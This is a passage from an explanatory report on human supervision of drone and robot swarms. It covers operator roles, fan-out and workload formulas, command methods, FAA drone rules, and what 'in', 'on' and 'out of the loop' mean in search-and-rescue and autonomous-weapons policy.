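The handover also creates work and can cause delay. The colleague has to learn why this drone matters, where the warm patch is and which gap in the branches to use. The supervisor has to remember that somebody else has the drone and leave it out of the next command to the group. If the engineer is already dealing with a failing radio network, the drone has to wait.

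Scholtz and Bahrami allowed for both arrangements, since their supervisor could assign an operator to a robot in trouble or help it personally. The OFFSET experience suggests that a team can routinely assign an operator. It does not show whether the team would find the hiker sooner that way, and a small rescue team may have no second person to assign.

### Where the two lists part

The OFFSET roles overlap with Scholtz's, but few of them match neatly.

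| OFFSET role | Closest role in Scholtz's list | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Supervisor | Reaches the robots only through other people |
| Swarm operator | Supervisor in daily work, peer in authority | Directs the whole swarm but does not own the plan |
| Swarm health engineer | Operator, and partly mechanic | Also looks after the network between the robots |
| Field operations officer | None | Manages people, equipment and safety |
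| Field support | Mechanic | Also fetches and prepares vehicles that are in working order |

The swarm operator fits Scholtz's roles least well, even though one of them is also called "operator". Scholtz's operator works on the internals of one robot, while the swarm operator sets tasks for dozens of robots and monitors their progress, which is mission-level supervision. But Scholtz lets only the supervisor change goals, and in RISE the commander does that. The OFFSET team divided the work of Scholtz's supervisor between the operator, who oversees the robots, and the commander, who has authority over the mission.

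The health engineer does the work of Scholtz's operator and part of the mechanic's. Someone investigating a fault remotely may not know at first whether it lies in the software or the hardware, so it is practical for one person to handle both and send field support when the robot needs hands-on work.

The OFFSET list omits peers and bystanders because it covers only the people who ran the swarm. A soldier following the robots into a building would still need to know what they were about to do.

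Part of the list also reflects the equipment of the time. Taranta and colleagues attribute the field operations officer's role to how the experiments worked, including the vehicles' short battery life and the safety requirements of testing so many at once. They expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology matures. They do not predict this for the commander or the swarm operator, whose work comes from the mission.

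### Several people sharing one swarm

People can also do the same job and divide the robots between them. *Multi-Operator Control of Connectivity-Preserving Robot Swarms* (Miyauchi, 2024) considers people who explore a large site looking for tasks, each with a group of robots. The site has no general communications network, so some of the robots spread out between the people and relay their messages. A person who finds a task too large for their group can ask another person for more robots. If that person accepts, robots leave their group and travel along the relay network to join the group that needs them.

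Miyauchi designed the robots' behaviour using supervisory control theory. A designer formally specifies what the robots can do and what they must do, and the method produces a controller that keeps to both. Despite its name, the method is separate from Sheridan's idea of a person supervising a machine.

Moving robots between tasks changes how the swarm divides its effort, which looks like a supervisor's decision in Scholtz's scheme. Here, two people of equal rank settle it by asking and agreeing. In the forest, a searcher at the lake might ask for ten of the drones over the ridge. The colleague on the ridge would have to judge whether the lake was more urgent, perhaps knowing little about the situation there. A supervisor with a view of both places might decide better, as long as the radio link held.

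In Miyauchi's user study, 52 participants tried the system in a simulated environment. They worked in pairs under different limits on communication, and each person saw only a local, first-person view. The ability to share robots encouraged them to switch between working independently and working together as the situation required. It also reduced the swarm's energy use but slightly increased workload, probably because every request gives someone another decision to make.

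Miyauchi later extended the system to any number of people and simulated up to six groups with 144 robots in total. The network kept working with as many as 40 robots travelling along it. These simulations are good evidence that the robots' part of the system can scale up. But the evidence about human behaviour comes from pairs, and six people bargaining over the same robots might behave very differently.

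### One pilot and four drones

Aviation rules divide roles by what each person is responsible for. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most commercial drones under Part 107. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, the pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in sight for the whole flight unless the FAA grants a waiver. The remote pilot in command, who holds an FAA certificate, is responsible for the flight.

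For a long time, a pilot could fly only one drone at a time. In September 2025, the FAA allowed one remote pilot in command at the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department to oversee up to four drones at once. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. The FAA has since created a quicker process for public safety organisations, and 12 more agencies have received waivers, including the police in New York City and San Francisco. This account comes from *The BVLOS revolution continues* (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight"), an advertisement by Skydio, which made the drones in Las Vegas.

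According to Skydio, the FAA requires applicants to explain how one pilot can supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. Skydio answers that its software does most of the flying. The pilot sees all the drones on a map, with live video from each, and can pause them, lower them or send them home with a single command. A pilot might send a fresh drone to relieve one with a low battery, or start four inspections at the same time and monitor them. Skydio has an obvious interest in describing this as easy, and its advertisement includes no measurements of the pilots' workload.

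The approvals build on earlier ones that limited single drones to areas where crewed aircraft rarely fly, typically at or below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure. The newer approvals therefore do not show that one pilot could safely manage four drones in busier airspace.

A Skydio pilot overseeing four police drones on separate calls can switch to any of them with one click and fly it manually. In Scholtz's terms, the pilot then changes from supervisor to operator, but in the FAA's terms they remain pilot in command of all four drones, including the three not being flown manually. The drones are not a swarm, because each has its own destination and none takes its course from its neighbours, but they are still a useful comparison with Scholtz's roles.

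### The proposed rule for flights beyond sight

A second set of rules, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight without a separate waiver for each one. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the agency sent the final version to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July 2026. The rule was still under review when AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the FAA had until 7 December to issue it.

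The proposed roles are not yet law, though they may not change much. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry audience that the published proposal was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* sets out two required positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including whether staff are properly trained and flights comply with the regulations. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate. The company would instead be mainly responsible for ensuring that its people were qualified, according to Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here*.

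These titles also only partly match Scholtz's. The operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of every drone but would not deal with the aircraft directly. The role resembles the OFFSET field operations officer at least as much as Scholtz's supervisor. The flight coordinator, who watches the drones and steps in when something goes wrong, does more of what Scholtz meant by supervision.

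One coordinator could monitor several drones. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide by the training company Pilot Institute, adds that the manufacturer's manual would have to state how many aircraft each coordinator may handle. The FAA would judge proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. A coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the particular model, supervised by a qualified colleague. Total fleet size would also be limited. An organisation with a permit for public safety work could have at most 25 drones, too few for the 40 over the forest. Larger or riskier operations would generally need a certificate, which involves closer checks.

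The coordinator's controls have caused more argument than the job title. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reported that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems rather than fly the drones directly. Industry groups objected that this would effectively rule out traditional control by a pilot. DroneUp, a drone company, opposed removing the remote pilot's role, arguing that "flight coordinator" was an ambiguous term for a job on which safety depends. It wanted more thorough training and, if the old role was not restored, the title "Remote Operational Control Specialist" instead.

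Both companies and pilots have an interest in the outcome, but the objection about controls raises a practical problem. The FAA expects coordinators to intervene, and under the proposal they would probably do so by telling a drone to hold its position, change its route or land. This may well be safer than letting someone with five hours' experience fly by hand in an emergency, but it would also limit the response to the warm patch. The coordinator at the forest console could send the drone down for a closer look, but if its software classified the gap in the branches as too narrow, nobody could try to fly it through by hand.

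## From steering one robot to setting the mission

A person can act on a swarm at several levels, from turning one camera or flying one drone by hand to giving the whole swarm a new area to search. These levels make very different demands on attention. The proposed rule would probably not let a flight coordinator fly a drone by hand.

### Levels of command at a forest fire

In *Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting*, Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues (2020) asked three unit commanders and five firefighters from two Swedish fire departments how they would use a swarm. Both departments already flew single drones at fires. In workshops, the participants talked through a typical forest fire with one drone, using plastic cubes on a printed map as drones and fire engines. They then went through the same fire with an imagined swarm, including large drones that would drop water.

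From these accounts the researchers built a model in which a person can act on:

- the payload, meaning a drone's camera, sensors or cargo, as when the person picks the exact spot where one drone drops its water;
- a single drone, which the person can send to scout an area or fly by hand;
- a subswarm, such as the drones whose searchlights help firefighters work at night;
- the whole swarm, which the person moves to a general area, gives its tasks and monitors.

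The mission is the level above these, and the unit commander is responsible for it. The commander deals with the swarm and the person controlling it as a single unit. The study covered little of this level.

During a fire, the person would keep moving between levels and within them, for example from one drone to the next. They would also use the payload at every other level, because nearly everything they know about the fire comes through the drones' sensors. For example, they might switch to infrared cameras while controlling one drone or all of them.

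According to Bjurling and colleagues, most research on people and swarms had covered only commands to the whole swarm or a subswarm, so it had missed the difficulty of flying one drone while keeping track of the rest. Their own evidence is also limited, because nobody in the workshops had a swarm to fly. The model shows which levels firefighters expect to need, but not what would make them move between levels.

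### How effort grows with the number of robots

Direct control fails first as a swarm grows, because a drone flown by hand needs almost constant attention, so its operator can't fly a second one. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) compared this to driving, since nobody can drive two cars at once.

Commands that take less attention can still overwhelm a person if there are enough robots. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, sort commands by how a person's effort grows with the number of robots, $n$. They borrow their notation from computer science, where it describes how a program's running time grows with its input size.

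- **O(1)** means constant effort. Drawing a search area on a map takes one action, whether 4 drones or 400 will search it.
- **O(n)** means that effort grows in proportion to the number of robots. Setting a separate route for each of 40 drones takes ten times as much work as doing it for four.
- **O(>n)** means that effort grows faster than the number of robots, because the person has to coordinate them. If two robots are pushing a box and one pushes its corner too far, the person must correct the box's path with the other robot and then go back to the first.

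Coordination can quickly become unmanageable as robots are added. In an extreme case, a person who had to check every pair of drones for conflicts would have 6 pairs to check with 4 drones and 780 with 40. Sycara and Lewis expect O(>n) control, where the operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots, to be extremely difficult even with a few robots. O(n) control, where effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, is more predictable, and a team can handle more robots by adding people, as long as the robots work independently.

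O(1) commands, which take the same effort however many robots there are, only work if the robots can coordinate themselves. Designers have to build that behaviour in beforehand, which makes it hard for an operator to get the swarm to do anything else during a mission. Kolling and colleagues add that splitting a swarm and commanding the parts separately raises the effort towards O(n) or beyond.

The forest search would involve all of these. Sending the swarm to the valley is O(1), while examining an unclear heat image from each drone is O(n). Guiding several drones under the same trees without collisions would be O(>n).

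### A limit on robots per person

The fan-out formula, which helped to explain how one person could command 174 vehicles, describes O(n) control. It can also take this form:

$$\text{robots per person} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

The fraction is the number of other robots a person can deal with before the first needs attention again, and the 1 is that first robot.

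If a drone needs 10 seconds of attention and can then fly alone for 90, one person can look after at most $90/10 + 1 = 10$ drones. To look after all 40 drones over the forest, the person would need each one to fly alone for $39 \times 10 = 390$ seconds, or six and a half minutes.

Neglect time depends partly on the minimum performance someone chooses to accept. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, also point out that slowing a robot down is an easy way to increase its neglect time without improving anything else. The person can neglect the robot for longer because it takes longer to reach an obstacle, but it may also take longer to finish the job.

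Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, spell out the formula's other assumptions. The robots are identical and independent, and none of them ever has to wait for the person. In practice, two drones may need help at the same time, or the person may not notice that a drone needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time, $WT$, to the interaction time, $IT$, while $NT$ is again the neglect time:

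$$\text{robots per person} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds on average, the limit falls from ten drones to four. Looking after 40 drones would then require a neglect time of 19.5 minutes, close to the longest battery life Brown and Adams reported for their aircraft.

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation to test the effect of waiting, with each participant supervising four military aircraft. Including the waits reduced the predicted limit by up to 67%, mainly because people failed to notice that an aircraft needed attention. Even when the software acted by itself unless the person objected, waiting reduced the limit by 36%.

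Even with no waiting, a person handling the maximum number of drones has no time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example without waiting, a person is that busy with more than seven drones.

A good display can shorten the time a robot waits for help. In simulated rescue missions that Sycara and Lewis describe, people did better when robots in difficulty signalled for help. They did worse when the display showed requests one at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed the whole list.

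Olsen and Wood measured fan-out directly by counting how many robots were making progress at any one time. Each participant had 18 simulated robots and raced for cash prizes to reach ten targets in a maze. The average fan-out was 1.46 for robots that stopped at obstacles, 2.94 for robots that bounced off them and 5.11 for robots that could plan a short way ahead. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the planning robots averaged 9.09. All the robots had the same controls, so these differences came from the robots' abilities and the terrain. A limit measured with drones over open fields would therefore be a poor guide to how many of the same drones one person could operate in a forest.

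Participants also intervened earlier than the robots needed, because they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust a robot to get past an obstacle. Interaction time was more complicated than the formula implies, because besides giving a command, a person has to choose which robot to attend to, remember what it was doing and work out what is wrong. Choosing a robot and remembering what it was doing probably take longer as the number of robots grows.

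In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) argues that older fan-out formulas are too optimistic because neglect time mixes what a robot can do alone with how a person chooses to divide their attention. A model that separated the two predicted fan-out more accurately in three experiments. Perkins also found that commanding robots in groups lets one person manage more of them but makes it harder to observe and direct any single robot.

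Robots in a swarm react to each other, so the assumption that robots are independent fits a swarm particularly badly. These reactions also allow one command to reach the whole swarm. Kolling and colleagues divide the ways of doing this into choosing a behaviour, changing the settings, changing the surroundings and steering a leader.

### Choosing a behaviour

The simplest way to command a swarm is to choose from a library of ready-made behaviours, such as spreading out, gathering or moving in a certain direction. The person sends the choice to all the robots or to a selected group. Each robot then follows the rule for that behaviour until another command arrives.

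Some systems offer "plays", a term from team sports for a prepared plan that the players know by name. The "overhead scan" in RISE works much like a play. Sycara and Lewis mention Playbook, a system of this kind, but warn that coordinating robots by assigned roles takes so much communication that it becomes too slow for very large groups. Behaviours that emerge from local rules avoid this problem, though the person can no longer decide which robot does what.

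The hard part is predicting what a behaviour will do in a particular place. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a simulated swarm scattered among obstacles and had to choose whether to make it disperse or gather, aiming to cover as much ground as possible. Over 50 trials, the proportion of correct choices rose from 60% to 80%. People can evidently learn to predict a swarm to some extent, but they still made mistakes with only two options, and choosing from more would presumably be harder.

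### Changing the settings

A person can also keep the same behaviour and change its parameters, such as the gain $c$ that sets how strongly drones pull together, or the distance they try to keep between them. Every robot receives the same new value, but the effect on the swarm depends on how the robots then react to one another.

Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021), in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, show how surprising this can be with only two drones. The drones hover 100 metres apart and receive an instruction to keep a gap of 50 metres. They accelerate towards each other, reach a speed of 10 metres per second and start to brake when the gap is right. By the time they stop, they are too close, so they fly apart again and overshoot in the other direction. They go on doing this indefinitely. The overshoot is:

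$$\text{overshoot} = \frac{v^2}{a}$$

Here $v$ is each drone's speed and $a$ is its acceleration and braking rate. With an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the overshoot is 10 metres and the gap swings between 40 and 60 metres. Halving the acceleration doubles the overshoot, so the gap swings between 30 and 70 metres. A person who lowered the acceleration to steady the drones would make the swings larger.

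Better control software could damp this oscillation, but a person looking at a slider marked "acceleration" would be unlikely to foresee it. Kolling and colleagues note that designers usually set parameters before a mission, and that few studies have considered changing them mid-mission. One proposed system, which had not been tested with users, would let a person adjust the "personality" of simulated drones, including their conformity, which affects whether a drone follows the person's suggestions about where to look.

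### Changing the surroundings

The person can instead change what the robots react to, leaving their rules and settings alone. They might place a virtual beacon on a map that makes any robot within range come closer, keep away or head in a certain direction. Another method uses virtual pheromones, which imitate the chemical trails of ants and gradually fade. Any robot that comes near a beacon or pheromone while it lasts will respond to it, so the person sends nothing to a particular robot.

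These methods can scale to very large groups. Kolling and colleagues mention a demonstration in which people used virtual pheromones to control up to 50,000 simulated robots. Saffre and colleagues propose letting a person "paint" a region of any shape on a digital map to mark it as important. The drones could then patrol it for hours or days and decide among themselves when each should recharge.

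In the forest, a beacon over the warm patch would bring drones to it without anybody choosing which ones. The person could not be sure how many would come or how soon. If the beacon's range were too wide, it might also draw all the drones away from the ridge. In one foraging experiment, untrained people did better when they selected robots and gave them a behaviour than when they placed beacons.

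### Steering a leader

In the remaining method, a person directly controls one robot, and the others react to it. In the simplest version, called explicit, nearby robots recognise the leader and follow its heading, and the change passes from neighbour to neighbour. In the tacit version, the leader looks like any other robot and influences its neighbours only through the average they calculate.

A drone might set its heading to the average of its four neighbours' headings, with one of those neighbours acting as a tacit leader. If the leader turns 40 degrees and the other three fly straight on, the drone at first turns only 10 degrees. With an explicit leader, it would turn the full 40. Kolling and colleagues report that people had better control with explicit leaders, although tacit leaders worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors.

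Steering a leader seems to contradict the claim that direct control does not scale, because one leader might guide 10 followers or 100. The operator's effort would be the same in both cases, or O(1) in the notation of Sycara and Lewis.

However, O(1) means that the effort stays constant as the swarm grows, and that effort can still be very high. A person steering a leader by joystick has no more time for other work than a person flying a single drone, whereas a person who has drawn a search area is free to study the images. Leader control therefore lets one person direct many robots but does not reduce the attention that steering requires. Giving the leader a destination can reduce the burden, but the person is then no longer steering by hand.

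The evidence on whether leader control scales to larger swarms is mixed. Kolling and colleagues describe one study, with simulated and real robots, in which it scaled reasonably well, but the task involved no obstacles. *Human-guided Swarms* (2024) warns that steering leaders may become difficult and cumbersome as a swarm grows. The two are compatible, since obstacles such as trees or walls could easily cut followers off from a leader. Frequent changes of direction can also break a flock apart, so the timing of commands matters. The person steering the leader cannot tell from its movement alone whether the robots at the back are still following.

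A human leader can be useful to a swarm. In a small user study that Kolling and colleagues describe, swarms looking for sources of radiation did significantly better when a person steered one robot to influence the rest than when they were fully autonomous. Saffre and colleagues suggest piloting a leader for short periods, up to about the life of a battery, and giving the swarm abstract goals for longer periods.

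At the forest console, leader control could make it harder to inspect a warm patch with the drone that found it. If the other drones treat that drone as their leader, some of them could follow it down through the branches. The person could inspect the patch without disturbing the swarm by first stopping the others from following. But the controls would then need separate modes for flying a drone and for leading with it, and the person would have to remember which one is on.

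### Combining commands to robots and objects

An interface can let a person control a swarm at more than one level of detail, or granularity. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019) built a tablet app that places virtual copies of robots and objects over the camera's view of the real ones. Dragging an object's copy sets the object's destination, and the robots organise themselves to push it there. Dragging a robot's copy moves only that robot.

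Ten participants used the app to move a real object into a marked area. In one task they could command only the robots, up to four, and needed a median of 52 commands. In the other they could also command the object; they needed a median of one command and rated the task as less demanding.

The result is clear evidence that specifying where an object should go is easier than pushing it there robot by robot. It is weaker evidence about combining the two kinds of command, because a median of one means that at least six of the ten participants gave only a single command, presumably to the object. Patel and colleagues also do not report varying the order of the tasks, so practice may have helped participants in the second.

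A separate set of ten trials gives a better reason to let the operator command individual robots. Five robots had two objects to move, but only one went to the second object, which it could not push alone. It waited until the first object had arrived and a person reassigned some of the other robots. In most trials, the second object would not have reached its destination without this help. The command to the object was enough unless the robots divided themselves poorly between the two objects, in which case the person needed finer control.

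Finer control also had a drawback, because when a person moved one robot, the others in its team stopped and waited until it reached its new position.

*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) then tested the idea with 28 students working in pairs. Each pair supervised eight real robots that had to place two objects to build a simple structure. In one condition, both people could use every kind of command and divide the work as they liked. In the other, one person could only send objects to the right area, and the second could only command robots to push them precisely into place. The order of the conditions varied.

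The median time was 7.93 minutes with free choice and 10.63 minutes with fixed jobs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Free choice had a clearer effect on workload, which the pair shared more evenly. With fixed jobs, the person sending objects had much less to do and was easily distracted. Participants reported more trust in each other and mostly more trust in the robots with free choice, and 25 of the 28 preferred it.

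This comparison changed two things at once, since the people with free choice had a wider range of commands and could also help each other. Pairs usually worked on different objects at the same time, and whoever finished first went to help. Patel and Pinciroli attribute the difference to the forced assignment of roles, so their study is better evidence against rigid roles than for any particular mixture of commands. It also suggests a risk in dividing the work as RISE does, with one person commanding the swarm and another looking after single robots. If few robots fail, the second person may have too little to do to stay alert.

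### Giving a swarm tasks in ordinary language

More recent work tries to make high-level commands easier to express. In *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*, De Cubber and Doroftei (2026) propose a system that takes a short spoken or typed instruction, such as telling two drones to patrol a perimeter. The software extracts the type of task, the place, the time and any conditions, then builds a plan from a fixed set of building blocks. A single drone might fly to the area, carry out a search pattern and return to base. For a small swarm, the software divides the area or the observation points between the drones.

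Before the drones start, the software checks that they can do the task and that the plan keeps them a safe distance apart and out of no-fly zones. It summarises the plan for the person, who can change or cancel it. During the mission, it reports progress on the task and leaves out most of the technical detail about each aircraft.

De Cubber and Doroftei deliberately limit what the system will accept. Freer language would let people express more, but it would also make the drones' behaviour less predictable and could leave the person with more to check. For the same reason, the software coordinates the drones explicitly rather than relying on emergent behaviour. By Kolling and colleagues' definition, the group is therefore closer to an ordinary multi-robot team than to a swarm. The underlying commands are much like plays, though people word them in a new way.

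The paper describes a design and reports no trial with users, so it cannot show whether speaking is quicker or less tiring than drawing on a map. People also leave a lot out when they give instructions in ordinary language. The person at the forest console might tell the drones to keep an eye on the lake, meaning that one drone should hover there. If the software prepared a patrol of ten instead, the person could see this in the summary and correct it before the drones left the ridge.

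## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The loop is the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Suppose the software at the forest console has turned a request to watch the lake into a patrol of ten drones. Many writers would describe the person as "in the loop" if the drones stay over the ridge until the person accepts the plan. The person is "on the loop" if the drones leave after half a minute unless the person cancels, and "out of the loop" if they leave without waiting and nobody can stop them.

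Writers on swarms do not use these terms consistently. "In the loop" can mean approving what the machines do or controlling them. Someone "out of the loop" may have no part in the decisions by design, or may be at the console but have lost track of events.

### Approving and controlling

Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer (2024) define three kinds of system in *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming*. A human-in-the-loop system needs a person's approval before it acts. A human-on-the-loop system sends a person updates and receives guidance from them. A human-out-of-the-loop system acts independently, though someone may guide it at the start or occasionally afterwards.

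*Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023), a review of 55 articles by researchers at the defence company Thales, uses "in the loop" in a more hands-on sense. It contrasts flying a single drone by hand with the higher-level work of managing a swarm's mission, and says that people may move from in the loop to on the loop and back again. Barca, who cites the review, defines both terms without mentioning approval. A person in the loop is actively involved in low-level decisions, while a person on the loop has a supervisory role.

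The same person can be in the loop in the approval sense but not in the hands-on sense. Someone who must approve every change to the search plan but never deals with individual drones is in the loop by Al-Husseini and colleagues' definition and on the loop by Barca's.

A Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians on 6 July 2026. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), people directed the drone towards the petrol station and its software then selected the specific target, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes partly from the wreckage, in which investigators found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition. If the investigators are right, people were closely involved in the flight, but nobody approved the final target.

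Even a single paper can mix the two senses. Al-Husseini and colleagues cite a Swedish study of firefighters by Bjurling and colleagues as an example of human-in-the-loop control. The firefighters expected to switch between flying one drone by hand and sending the whole swarm to a general area. They would have direct control at times, but the drones would not have to wait for approval. In the same passage, Al-Husseini and colleagues define a person who receives updates and gives guidance as on the loop.

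### The debate on autonomous weapons

The approval sense matters most in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the decision is whether to attack someone. Outlook India notes that the three loop terms are common in military and policy discussions but are not universally agreed legal categories.

The main US policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines its categories without them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published version, sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

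- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can also do this, but its design lets a person step in and stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage.

A semi-autonomous weapon roughly corresponds to having a person in the loop to give approval, and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon roughly corresponds to having a person on the loop. People are out of the loop once they have activated an autonomous weapon that has no such supervision.

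The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon has hardly changed since the first version of November 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted soon after its release. The current version replaces "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised". In the directive, an "operator" is anyone who operates a weapon or the vehicle carrying it, which is much broader than Scholtz's usage.

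A person in the loop only has to select the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, draw the person's attention to them, put the selected ones in order and choose when to fire. The person must select specific targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class such as "tanks". In the forest, the person could look at three heat images and allow the drones to inspect those, but allowing them to inspect any heat image they find would leave the selection to the drones.

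US policy does not require a person in the loop for every attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that, contrary to some news reports, the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It requires designs that allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They approve the weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it, rather than each attack.

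Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, criticised the Pentagon for repeating its 2012 phrase about an "appropriate level" of human judgment instead of clarifying it. The criticism seems fair, because the phrase could mean approving each target, watching the weapon and being ready to stop it, or deciding beforehand where and when to switch it on.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and, for the first time, put it on a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September. The update was still not public later that month, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo based on the *Washington Post*.

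The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action when needed. A system with a person on the loop would meet this definition even if that person approved nothing in advance.

The military's guidance on choosing targets gives "in the loop" another meaning. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revised guidance describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, and expects future systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. This is a stricter test than approval, because if the software proposes a target and a person clicks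 "yes", the person has approved the attack but the software arguably initiated it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves open what counts as critical and what the human does.

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which ended in Geneva on 5 September 2026, also considered a requirement for human approval. Anonymous sources told the *Washington Post*, according to Segye Ilbo, that late revisions led by the United States and Russia removed a provision for people to review AI-selected military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report significantly watered down, but said a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules.

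### When nobody answers

The difference between approval and a veto is clearest when the person says nothing. A drone that needs approval to go below the treetops will stay above them until someone answers, while one subject only to a veto will go down.

Requiring the operator's approval is safer when a wrong action would be worse than a late one, but answering requests from 40 drones one at a time could take up all of the operator's attention.

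A person with a veto has to respond only to the actions they want to stop. They still have to check that the others are acceptable, so a veto saves less work than it seems to.

A veto also has to arrive in time. Suppose a drone announces a descent and begins it after a warning time of $w$ seconds. If $d$ is the delay on the radio link in each direction, the person can stop the descent before it begins only if:

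$$2d + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} < w$$

A person who gets 10 seconds of warning and takes 4 seconds to notice it and 4 to decide has 2 seconds to spare if the link adds no delay. If the link adds 1.5 seconds each way, the total is 11 seconds and the veto arrives one second late. Barca identifies such delays as a significant problem in controlling distant swarms and adds that adversaries often jam radio channels in war.

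If the link fails completely, a drone that needs approval keeps waiting, but a drone that acts unless vetoed carries on and nobody can stop it. Its operator has gone from on the loop to out of the loop, although no one changed any settings. The 2012 Department of Defense directive guarded against a similar problem by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles be designed so that they could not select new targets by themselves if communications failed.

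Sometimes, however, the need for approval comes from policy rather than design. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. An order could remove that restriction without any change to the machine.

Speed is the main argument for a veto instead of prior approval. The 2023 directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from the senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they select only objects as targets. An incoming missile could hit before anyone approved shooting it down. The case for a veto is weaker for the drones over the forest, because a drone can usually hover for a few seconds while it waits for an answer. The case is stronger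 if the battery is nearly empty or the hiker may be bleeding.

A system can also combine the two arrangements. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits people intended must stop or get further human input before continuing. Similarly, a search drone could descend through a wide gap on its own but need permission for a narrow one.

### Two ways of being out of the loop

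Al-Husseini and colleagues use "out of the loop" to describe a system designed to make decisions without people. Steane and colleagues use the phrase for a person who is supposed to be following events but no longer is. They connect this state with boredom, fatigue and complacency, and warn that long periods on the loop may increase the risk of it.

A system's specification shows whether the system excludes people, but not whether a supervisor is paying attention. A tired supervisor might approve 30 drone descents in a row without looking at the images. The log would show a person in the loop for every decision, even though that person could not have said where any of the drones were going.

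Conversely, the leader of the rescue party on foot might follow every drone on a tablet that has no controls. She is out of the loop by design, but she may understand the search better than the person approving the descents.

A designer can deal with exclusion by adding a request for approval or a stop button. Neither reliably fixes inattention, and frequent requests might encourage the person to approve without looking. Steane and colleagues mention the possibility of monitoring people's bodies for signs that they are losing track, and using those signs to move tasks between people and machines or to bring the person back into the loop.

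### Loop position and role

Steane and colleagues treat moves between these positions as changes of role. That makes sense if "in the loop" means steering by hand, because a supervisor who starts steering becomes an operator in Scholtz's terms. But if it means approving actions, loop position is separate from role, because a supervisor who must approve every action is in the loop without steering.

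The following arrangements, all from the forest search, show how the two can vary separately.

| | Mission level | Single-robot level |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The software proposes moving ten drones from the lake to the ridge, and they stay where they are until the person agrees | A drone finds a warm patch and waits for permission to go down for a closer look |
| Veto | The software announces the same move, and the drones leave after 30 seconds unless the person cancels | The drone starts down by itself, and the person can call it back |
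| Direct command | The person draws a new search area over the ridge | The person flies the drone down by hand |

Barca's definition of "in the loop" clearly covers flying the drone by hand and probably covers approving its descent, since both involve the person in a low-level decision. Approving the move to the ridge counts only if "in the loop" means giving approval. The person who draws a new search area is a supervisor by any of these accounts, but they are not approving or vetoing anything, because the idea was theirs.

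The person in the table can remain a supervisor when both kinds of decision change from needing their approval to being open to their veto. They have the same authority over the search plan and still don't steer. The change affects how often they need to act and what happens if they look away.

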